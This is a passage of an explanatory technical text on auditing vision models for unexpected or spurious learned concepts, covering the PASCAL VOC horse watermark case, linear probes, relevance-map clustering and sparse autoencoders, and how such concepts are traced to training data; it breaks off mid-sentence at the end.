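# Identifying Unexpected or Unexplained Concepts in Vision Models and Tracing Them to Training Data

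## Learned concepts in vision models and when one counts as unexpected

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a label, a score or a set of similar images. Engineers choose its design and training procedure rather than writing its rules by hand. The procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights over many example images until the outputs are good enough. Here, a *concept* is a visual property, such as fur, wheels or a strip of sky, that some part of the trained model responds to consistently, whether or not people have a word for it. Designers intend the model to learn some concepts and not others, and a model can score well on tests without revealing any of the unintended ones.

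The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a model must identify which of twenty kinds of object each picture contains. Researchers had used it for years when *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015; Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on it. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image regions in one long vector and passes it to a linear classifier. The network was well ahead over all twenty classes, but the two were nearly level on horses, with an average precision (a score for ranking true horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

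The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits a model's output $f(x)$ into a contribution $R_p$ from each pixel, so that $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$, and displays the contributions as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom-left corner, which contained a small copyright tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports such source tags on about a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets. Editing the tag out of a correctly classified horse picture made the Fisher vector model stop detecting a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow made the model detect one. Removing the tag left the neural network's output almost unchanged. These tests used single pictures, but the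 average heatmap for the whole class has the same bright corner, so the Fisher vector model's reliance on the tag was general.

To explain why the Fisher vector model picked up the tag and the network did not, Lapuschkin and colleagues point to the Fisher vector design and the small, rather uniform training set. The design divides the image into areas and gives each its own block of numbers, so a linear classifier can put heavy weight on whatever tends to be at the bottom left. The network had first learned from ImageNet, a far larger collection. Its final training used the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector model's used the 2007 edition, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The network also took a shortcut for aeroplanes, relying partly on the padding added at the picture's borders to make it square. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for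 all twenty classes by hand, and found it only by clustering the heatmaps automatically.

The horse case gives an auditor three questions to ask about a concept, namely what the model learned, whether the model uses it, and where it came from. The model learned to respond to a tag in a corner of the image. Cutting out the tag or pasting it in changes the answer, so the model does use it. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the concept to the benchmark's images, which its makers crawled automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, ask the same three questions of modern networks. Treating the answer to one question as the answer to another causes a good deal of confusion, because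 a model can contain a concept that doesn't affect its output, or use one that came from somewhere other than the data the auditor has.

### Layers, activations and training

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one, and these numbers are its activations. A single neuron $j$ computes

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where the $a_i$ are activations from the layer below, $\rho$ is a simple function (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and the weights $w_{ij}$ and $b_j$ are what training adjusts. For a given image, the activations of one layer form a vector. Most of an auditor's work is on such vectors.

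Most vision models are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information at each layer. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer, DINOv3-Base, that they had adapted to recognise individual gorillas in camera-trap pictures. The model turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patch tokens and adds 5 other tokens. At each layer, the researchers averaged all 201 tokens into one vector of 768 numbers, which discards information about where things were in the picture.

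The training objective matters more to an auditor than the architecture because it determines how much of what the model should learn was specified by people. In labelled training, people sort images into categories (1,000 in the usual version of ImageNet), and the model learns to predict the category. Self-supervised training needs no labels. Models in the DINO family, for example, learn to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture. Image-text training, with CLIP as the standard example, uses captioned pictures to train two networks, one for images and one for text, to place each picture close to its own caption in a shared space.

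A label gives the auditor a standard for judging whether a concept is unexpected. The label "horse", for example, does not cover copyright tags, so a concept for them would be unexpected. DINO trains without labels, so the auditor has no such standard, and the activations may reflect anything that helps match two views of a picture. Captions fall somewhere in between, since they describe a great deal but only what their writers happened to mention. The gorilla model adds a further objective, the triplet-margin loss, which pulls pictures of the same animal together and pushes pictures of different animals apart. Although that objective does not refer to sex or age, Nolting and colleagues found both in the activations.

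### Units, directions and probes

A *unit* is a single component whose activation an auditor can read, such as a neuron or a channel. A *direction* is a vector $\mathbf{t}$ in the activation space of one layer. If $\mathbf{t}$ has length one, the projection of an image's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ onto it is $\mathbf{t}^\top\mathbf{x}$, which measures how strongly the concept is present in that image.

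One way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a simple and usually linear classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and predicts a label that people have supplied. Experts had recorded the sex of the adult gorillas, so Nolting and colleagues could fit a probe for male against female. At the best layer it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on animals that neither the probe nor the gorilla training had included. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is chance.) The simplest alternative is to subtract one class average from the other,

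$$\mathbf{t} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{male}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{female}},$$

and that direction managed only 0.77. So "the direction for sex" in a model depends partly on how somebody went about finding it.

A successful probe shows that information can be read out linearly, but not that the model uses it. In the gorilla study, age was almost as readable as sex, at 0.89, but there was weaker evidence that the model used it. When the researchers pushed activations along the sex direction, 24% of the test pictures that had matched a different gorilla of the same sex now matched one of the opposite sex, compared with under 4% for random directions. Pushing along the age direction had a substantial effect only at strengths that also pushed many of the representations out of their normal range.

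Directions are harder to read than neurons, but they are useful because a neuron is only the direction along one coordinate axis, and a concept need not line up with an axis. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several unrelated triggers *polysemantic*.

A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. If they are spread evenly, along $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, the projection of each onto the others is $-\tfrac12$, whereas perpendicular directions would give 0. Each neuron then helps represent more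 than one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition: the features have to be sparse, meaning that few are present at a time, and the model has to tolerate some interference between them.

But a neuron can be polysemantic even when a layer has no more features than neurons. For example, a two-neuron layer can represent two features at right angles, along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Either feature alone brings the first neuron to 0.71, yet an auditor who reads along these diagonals can separate the two perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about rotated directions and adds that polysemantic units also occur in models with spare capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) agrees that polysemantic neurons alone do not imply superposition. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) treats a neuron that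 responds to squares and circles, but hardly at all to a triangle, as strong evidence for superposition. That inference seems too quick, because a rotation would produce the same pattern, and so would a single property that squares and circles share.

A name taken from the first few images that excite a neuron may cover only half of what the neuron responds to, and for an audit this matters more than the cause. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, are one attempt to find units that each respond to a single concept. There is good evidence that some concepts are linear, meaning that the model represents them as directions in its activations, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites counterexamples, in some models, to the claim that all concepts are.

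### Expected, unexpected, spurious, unexplained

A concept is *expected* if it matches an entry in the auditor's written list of what the model should rely on. For the ImageNet class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues wrote a list that included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, then looked for matching neurons in ResNet50v2, a convolutional network. They found neurons for curved horns.

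An *unexpected* concept matches nothing on the list, but it can still be legitimate. An auditor of the gorilla model might list facial features, scars and coat but not think of sex. The sex direction would then be unexpected but legitimate, because an animal's sex helps identify it. The same direction can be unexpected in one audit but not another. Nolting and colleagues deliberately looked for sex as a concept, so it was hardly unexpected to them.

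A *spurious* feature correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on markers in the chest X-rays. The markers differed between hospitals, and so did the prevalence of pneumonia. This example is well known, as is the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Neither snow nor a hospital marker belongs on a list of what a model *should* rely on, so both are unexpected by the definition above, even though they are now familiar. Dreyer and colleagues use "unexpected" more narrowly. They keep a second list of known spurious concepts and call a neuron unexpected only when it matches neither list. Delzer and Bender complain that separate research communities study much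 the same failure under different names. One of those names, Clever Hans, comes from a horse around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the person asking.

An *unexplained* concept affects or predicts something, but nobody can yet describe it. For example, neuron 800 in the third layer of ResNet50v2 contributes to the "ox" output. When Dreyer and colleagues automatically compared it with their list of text labels, no label fitted better than an empty text. The neuron was unexplained until they inspected the images that activated it most and saw watermarks. Another neuron with no matching label, number 1569, turned out to respond to palm trees. Whether a concept is unexplained therefore depends on what people currently know, which can change quickly. However, the same researchers report units in VGG-16, an older network, that play several roles at once and fit no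 description well. A match can also fail because the list of labels is poor, even if the neuron is not unusual.

Probes are of little help with concepts like these because they require labelled examples, and nobody labels a property they have not thought of.

### Four meanings of "came from this data"

If an auditor finds a concept and asks which data it came from, the question has at least four possible meanings, and the answers can be different sets of images.

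Tracing a concept to training data could mean finding the images where the concept appears. An auditor runs a collection of images through the model and keeps the *exemplars*, the images or patches that activate the unit most strongly. Exemplars show what the concept looks like and where it occurs, but not which images taught it to the model. The procedure works just as well on test images, which Dreyer and colleagues use to illustrate neurons, and the model cannot have learned anything from those. Their claim that the procedure generally identifies the training data responsible for a spurious concept is therefore too strong. Exemplars from the training set are only possible sources of the concept.

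It could mean the images that *constitute* a probe. The output of a linear probe can be written as a sum over its training images, in which image $i$ contributes

$$\tau_i(\mathbf{x}) = \lambda_i\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top\mathbf{x}$$

to the score of a new image $\mathbf{x}$, with $\lambda_i$ a coefficient from the fitting. In the gorilla study the largest contributors were disproportionately blackbacks, maturing males that are hard to tell from adult females. They appeared among the top contributors at four times their share of the data. Typical silverbacks and typical females have the most extreme scores on the sex axis, so they are what a search for exemplars would return, yet they contribute relatively little to fixing where the axis runs. The first two meanings select different animals for the same direction.

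A third meaning is counterfactual and covers the images whose removal from training would change the concept. Nolting and colleagues tested this on the probe by removing one gorilla image at a time and refitting. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.016, and removing some of the heaviest contributors slightly improved the probe. Retraining for every image or group of images soon takes too much compute, so researchers usually estimate the effect. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) scores training images for their part in a probe's learning of concepts such as snakes. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) computes influence scores for directions inside language models.

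Refitting a probe changes the auditor's instrument but not the model, so it cannot show which training data produced a concept in the model. The original DINOv3, before any gorilla training, already separated male from female gorillas about as well as the adapted model did, so the concept must come from something in DINOv3's own pretraining images. The gorilla photographs were used to fit the probe, and later training on them changed how the final layers represent sex. Editing the tag out of a test picture of a horse also leaves the model unchanged. It shows that the classifier uses the tag, but showing that the tagged photographs caused this would require retraining the classifier without them.

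The last meaning is the process used to collect the images. For the horses, this was an automatic crawl of a site where people watermark their horse pictures. For a set of polar bear images that Nolting and colleagues also examined, it was the choice of zoos. The set has 138,363 images but only 13 bears, and two of the zoos contributed only females, so the enclosure in the background partly reveals the bear's sex. A probe tested on one held-out bear at a time can use that clue whenever its training set includes another bear from the same zoo. The researchers therefore held out a whole zoo, and the probe reached a peak AUROC of 1.0, though on just two bears, and they rightly call the result preliminary. No single photograph in such a set causes the problem, so deleting a few would not help, but adding pictures of males from the zoos that supplied only females would.

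## Extracting candidate concepts from a model's activations

Probes need labelled examples, so they can test only for concepts that somebody has already thought of. An auditor with labels for 300 properties can train 300 probes, but even if all of them succeed, they will not reveal any other concepts the model represents.

Several other common tools have the same limit. A concept activation vector, for example, is a direction fitted to example pictures of the concept, so somebody has to collect the pictures first. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of work confirmation. In discovery, the method has to supply the concept, so the auditor extracts units or directions from the activations without labels and only then looks at what each one responds to. A unit or direction extracted this way is a *candidate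 concept* until somebody has described and tested it.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the images

Most of the procedure is the same for every extraction method. The auditor picks a layer, decides which tokens to keep, runs a collection of images through the model and saves the activation vectors. The auditor then fits the extraction method to these vectors and saves the exemplars for each resulting unit.

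The best layer depends on the concept. Beattie and colleagues compared six layers from the second half of DINOv3 models of three sizes, and units from later layers matched named objects better. But when they looked for the markings that separate butterfly subspecies, layer 22 of 24 worked better than the last layer. Neither result is strong evidence about watermarks or camera faults, so it is safer to extract concepts from several layers.

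Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra vector that summarizes the whole image, alongside the patch tokens. Patch tokens preserve location and are better for detecting small features. Suppose a copyright tag covers 2 of 256 patches, with a projection of 5 on those two and 0 elsewhere. The average over the image is 0.04, which is easily lost in noise, but the maximum is still 5. However, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a toolkit for studying vision transformers, found signs that information moves from the patches to the class token in the deeper layers of CLIP. An auditor who saves only one kind of token may therefore miss information in the other.

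An extraction method can only find concepts that appear in the images it is run on. The training images are the natural choice if the auditor has them, together with images from wherever people use the model. Running the method on one class at a time also helps because, as later results show, extraction methods are bad at finding rare concepts. A tag that appears in a fifth of one class's images is common within that class but rare in the whole collection.

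For each exemplar, the auditor should record the file, the patch's position and the activation. A few images from the middle of the unit's activation range are worth saving too, since the strongest exemplars may show only one of several things the unit responds to.

### Single neurons and matrix factorisation

Reading single neurons requires no fitting, so two auditors with the same model and images will get the same activations. It also involves no separate tool whose errors they could mistake for the model's. The watermark neuron in ResNet50v2 could be read this way.

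The trouble is polysemanticity. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured it with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each unit they took the set $C$ of classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category $h$ that contains them all. They then computed the share of that category which the unit covers,

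$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|},$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$. A unit that fires on every kind of whale and nothing else scores 1. A unit that fires on one whale and one woodwind instrument scores close to 0, because the smallest category containing both is enormous.

None of the 61,440 neurons across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model scored above 0.99. Sparse autoencoder features did clearly better, with 479 of 491,520 above that score, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors, but that is still only about one feature in a thousand. Any unit that fires on a single class gets the maximum score, and the measure can't be used to identify units for watermarks because watermarks are not an ImageNet category.

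Matrix factorisation looks for directions that need not line up with neurons. Stack the saved activation vectors into a matrix $X$, with one row per patch, and approximate it as

$$X \approx ZD.$$

Each row of $D$ is a direction, and each row of $Z$ gives the amount of each direction in one patch. Factorisation methods differ mainly in the constraints they place on $Z$ and $D$.

In k-means clustering, each row of $Z$ contains a single 1, so every patch gets exactly one concept. This poorly describes a patch that combines several concepts, such as one showing a wet brown dog. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any mixture of concepts, in positive or negative amounts, but forces their directions to be perpendicular. This limits the number of directions to the number of dimensions in the layer, and there is no particular reason why the model's concepts should be perpendicular. Non-negative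 matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can't cancel each other out. This suits layers that output no negative values. For transformer layers, which do output negative values, semi-non-negative factorisation (SemiNMF) allows negative numbers in $D$ but not in $Z$.

These methods take little compute, and an auditor who asks for 50 directions can look at all 50. Beattie and colleagues place CRAFT, a method by Fel and colleagues, in this family. CRAFT also estimates how important each extracted concept is to the model. The main drawback of these methods is that the auditor has to choose the number of directions, and a small number forces different concepts to share one.

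### Clustering relevance maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) works on heatmaps instead of activations. It automatically clusters a large number of them, so that each cluster can represent one way the model reaches its answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find that their network relied on border padding to recognise aeroplanes. Delzer and Bender explain that SpRAy is needed because inspecting individual heatmaps, however many, cannot show that a model *consistently* avoids a shortcut.

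*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the method to brain scans. The procedure, including the details of the clustering, is as follows.

1. Compute a relevance map for every image in a class, for example with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to a common low resolution. For the brain scans this was 2 mm.
3. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and keep the links between close neighbours. This gives a matrix $A$ in which $A_{ij}$ is large when maps $i$ and $j$ are alike.
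4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian $L = G - A$, where $G$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $A$.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from small to large and look for a gap. If the maps form $k$ groups with no links between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero.
6. Use the eigenvectors that belong to the small eigenvalues to assign each image to a group, then average the maps in each group and look at them.

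For example, suppose there are four maps, with a link of strength 1 between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The second is no longer zero, but the gap between it and the third still indicates two groups.

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The zeros fell into two clusters, one for images the model classified by colour and another for those it classified by shape. This was an easy, planted shortcut. For audits with many classes, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks the classes by how cleanly their clusters separate, so the auditor can start with the most suspicious.

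SpRAy's advantage is that it uses relevance maps computed from the model's output, so a concept that the model contains but ignores should leave little trace in them. However, this means SpRAy needs an output to explain, which limits its use on DINO, which has no classes. Comparing maps pixel by pixel also favours concepts that appear in the same place across images, such as a tag in the bottom-left corner, over those whose position varies. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest comparing Fourier transforms of the maps instead. SpRAy also produces a group of images with an average heatmap, not a direction in the model, so an auditor who wants to remove the concept still has to find the units behind it.

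### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also a way of writing $X \approx ZD$. It allows many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but only a few may be active at a time. It consists of two small parts that the auditor trains on the saved activations. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

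$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column $\mathbf{d}_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and $z_j$ measures how much of it the SAE finds in the patch. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

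The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and it pushes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero.

For example, an SAE can separate the three concepts in the two-neuron layer described earlier. Let its directions be $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $\mathbf{d}_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, with the same vectors as the rows of the encoder and all biases zero. An image that contains only the second concept, at strength 2, gives $\mathbf{x}=(-1,\,1.73)$. Its projections onto the three directions are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving $\mathbf{z}=(0,2,0)$, and the decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ perfectly.

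With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss for this image is $0 + 0.1\times 2 = 0.2$. An SAE that output 1.95 instead of 2 would have a slightly lower loss of $0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975$. The penalty therefore makes the SAE slightly underestimate the strength of every concept.

The SAE does worse on a second image, which contains the first concept at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so that $\mathbf{x}=(1.5,\,0.87)$. The projections are $1.5$, $0$ and $-1.5$, and the SAE outputs $\mathbf{z}=(1.5,0,0)$. The second concept is missing from the output, although it is in the image and in the activations. The reconstruction loses a quarter of the squared length of $\mathbf{x}$. In high-dimensional layers, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, which reduces this interference, but a one-step encoder still has this limitation.

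The TopK variant of the SAE drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. The Matryoshka variant trains nested dictionaries, so the first few features must give a rough reconstruction on their own and the later ones add detail.

The auditor must choose the dictionary size and how many features may be active, and there are no agreed settings for images. Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 active features per patch in CLIP, against 12 to 74 per token in the small language model GPT-2. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, some features were still polysemantic. They suggest several explanations, including that images are denser than text, but do not settle on one.

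### Testing extraction by rediscovery

When a method finds a previously unknown concept, there is no ground truth to check it against. Beattie and colleagues therefore hid known concepts and tested whether extraction would recover them.

One study ran ImageNet images through DINOv3 and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 16,384 features on 100 million patch tokens from the final layer. It then tested the SAEs on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which people have outlined the objects and surfaces. For each of the 151 classes it used, the study found the single feature that best predicted the class. It did the same for the k-means, PCA and SemiNMF baselines.

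| Method | Active units per patch | Variance not reconstructed | Mean average precision | Classes recovered | Purity of top patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 50.8% | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 256 | 28.8% | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 29.8% | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE (ReLU) | 379 | 16.6% | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| SAE (Matryoshka with TopK) | 64 | 20.7% | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

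A class counts as recovered if some unit reaches an average precision of at least 0.3 for it. The best SAE recovered about 87 of the 151 classes, and PCA recovered about 12. Purity is the share of a unit's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. K-means had slightly higher purity than both SAEs in the table, but a cluster can be very pure and still capture only a small part of a class.

The SAEs' lead may come partly from having more units to choose from, since PCA had at most 1,024 components. But the number of units alone doesn't explain it, because k-means had 16,384 clusters and recovered almost nothing. The choice of model also matters a lot. The same kind of SAE recovered only 9.2% of classes on Perception Encoder, which was trained with images and text.

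The researchers repeated the test on fish, training on 56,300 photographs and checking for ten body parts in 4,600 others. The SAE recovered seven of the ten, with a mean average precision of 0.543. Parts that covered many patches, such as the head, were easier to recover than parts that covered few.

Finding the best unit for "dorsal fin" still requires labels for dorsal fins. The butterfly experiment came closer to an audit, because it used only the species of each specimen. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have subspecies that mimic each other so well that they can look almost identical. The researchers took each feature's highest activation in each image and scored the feature by

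$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2}-\frac12\right|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the two species and $U$ is the Mann-Whitney statistic. The fraction $U/(n_1n_2)$ is an AUROC, so a score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. In all three pairs of mimics, the top feature corresponded to a marking that biologists already use to tell the two apart. Of the top five features for each pair, between 60% and 100% did. A co-author made these judgements by eye, and three pairs is a small sample.

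These results are only indirect evidence about finding *new* concepts, as the researchers acknowledge. People tend to name things that are common, large and easy to see, and an SAE finds those most easily too. The researchers also used the ADE20K training labels to choose the best SAE from several trained with different settings. An auditor looking for an unknown concept has no labels for it and can't tune the method that way.

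### The case for using SAEs to discover

SAEs have done badly in some large evaluations on text. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a defence of SAEs, includes critics' evidence from 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the original activations. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, simple methods such as logistic regression and prompting a language model beat SAEs at detecting concepts, and prompting also beat them at steering a model's output towards a concept.

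Peng and colleagues reply that in all of these tasks, somebody named the concept beforehand. An SAE should do worse than a probe on such tasks, because the probe can use all the information about the concept in the activations, and the SAE's reconstruction can't contain more than that. But unlike a probe, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody asked for. They cite successes in this use, such as finding which concepts predict clicks on news headlines.

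They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have given it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. This definition suits auditing, where the discovery can be that a model responds to something familiar, such as a copyright tag.

The argument is right that losing to a probe is no reason to avoid SAEs for discovery, but it is weaker evidence that the list an SAE produces is any good. An auditor would waste time on entries that were artifacts of the SAE's training and would overlook concepts missing from the list. The examples supporting the argument also come mainly from text. Several later evaluations directly address both concerns.

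### Missing and invented features

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compares SAE features with human-annotated attributes in bird photographs and object labels in everyday scenes. One attribute may be split between features. For instance, a striped belly might activate one feature for stripes and another for bellies. The paper therefore matches each attribute to a group of up to three features. It chooses the best match first, sets aside the positive images that feature covers, and then chooses the feature that best fits the rest.

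The groups matched better than single features, but every type of SAE did much worse than linear probes trained on the same activations. The SAE's features captured only part of the information in the model, so a concept's absence from an SAE's list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

They also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures differing in one attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off correctly. Trained SAEs clearly passed, and untrained ones scored close to zero. However, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs on birds, the response peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. They recommend moderate sizes, but they tested 128 to 4,096 features on whole-image vectors, so this may not carry over to SAEs trained on patches.

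More worrying results come from work on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true directions, especially the rare ones. This is a serious problem for an audit, because an unexpected concept may well be rare.

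The same researchers then trained SAEs on real language models with one part held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's behaviour. So good scores on such tests can't show that an SAE has learned the model's own directions.

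These comparisons don't show that SAE features are no better than random ones, because the baselines still learn a good deal. With a frozen decoder, for example, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. Another baseline lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. This constraint is loose in a high-dimensional space, where a vector can meet it and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept. Klotz and colleagues used a completely untrained SAE as their control and found a clear difference.

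An auditor also cannot rely on a single summary score for images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared the usual measures of interpretability for vision SAEs and found that they do not correlate with one another. They also do not correlate with an automatic score, checked in a user study, that measures how well a written description predicts a feature's activations.

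### Do the same features come back?

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which depend on the random seed. A feature that belongs to the model ought to reappear when the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features between SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds, based on how closely the features' directions agreed. Many features had no close counterpart, according to Li's (2026) summary of this work in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

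Two features can point the same way and still fire on different parts of an image, so Li compared what they do. He removed a feature from the model's activations, recorded the change $\delta$ in the output, and did the same with its partner from another seed to get $\delta'$. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

with the sums running over a set of images. Of 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP (another model trained with images and text), and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. Only 8%, 33% and 57% of the sampled features passed with all four of the other seeds.

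No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions. This is unsurprising, since a random direction rarely lies close to a learned one, but it shows that the test isn't trivially easy. Li also allowed combinations of features as replacements, because the failures could have occurred when one feature split into several in the other SAE, but the number of passes barely rose. However, these SAEs were trained on just 4,000 images each, and larger training sets might give more consistent features.

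Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide some evidence on the other side. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that if a model's representations are sparse sums of basic features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs of around 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Unlike Li, they used text instead of images and compared features by similarity instead of the effect of removal. The two results are compatible if common features tend to recur and rare ones don't, but nobody has shown that this explains Li's failures.

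Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for large vision models, are meant to cure the instability. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE has to build each one as a weighted average of real activation vectors,

$$\mathbf{d}_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad w_{ji}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_{ji}=1.$$

This constraint keeps the directions close to things that occur in the data and limits how much they can differ between training runs. But Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that attributes the stability to how these SAEs are initialised and how stability is measured. If runs agree because they start from nearly the same values, their agreement is weak evidence that the features belong to the model. The constraint seems worth trying, but the features still need to be checked.

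### Checks to run before trusting a candidate

The auditor should repeat the extraction with several new seeds and note which candidates return. Matching directions is not enough, for the reason Li gives, but there is a cheap way to do better. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations across all patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The relative difference between what the two features add to the layer is

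$$1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

With $r=1$ and $c=\rho=0.95$, this is about 0.20, under the same limit of 0.25. If $\rho$ drops to 0.7, it rises to 0.67, even though the directions agree just as well. This rule doesn't require running the rest of the model, and in Li's main comparison it mispredicted the full test's result for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs. Li added the rule after seeing the first results, though it also did well on new images and new features. A candidate that does not return may still be real, but the auditor should ask for more evidence before relying on it.

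Extracting features a second time, from a copy of the model with random weights, helps to separate what the model learned from what was already in the images. Even an untrained network passes on some information about brightness, colour and edges, and an SAE may turn this into clear features. If a "blue sky" feature appears just as clearly in the untrained copy, its existence is no evidence that training produced it. Korznikov and colleagues, and Klotz and colleagues, instead randomised the SAE and left the model unchanged. An auditor needs both controls, since either the SAE or the images could be responsible for a convincing feature.

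Finally, the auditor should report how much of the activation the method failed to reconstruct. For SAEs the usual figure is

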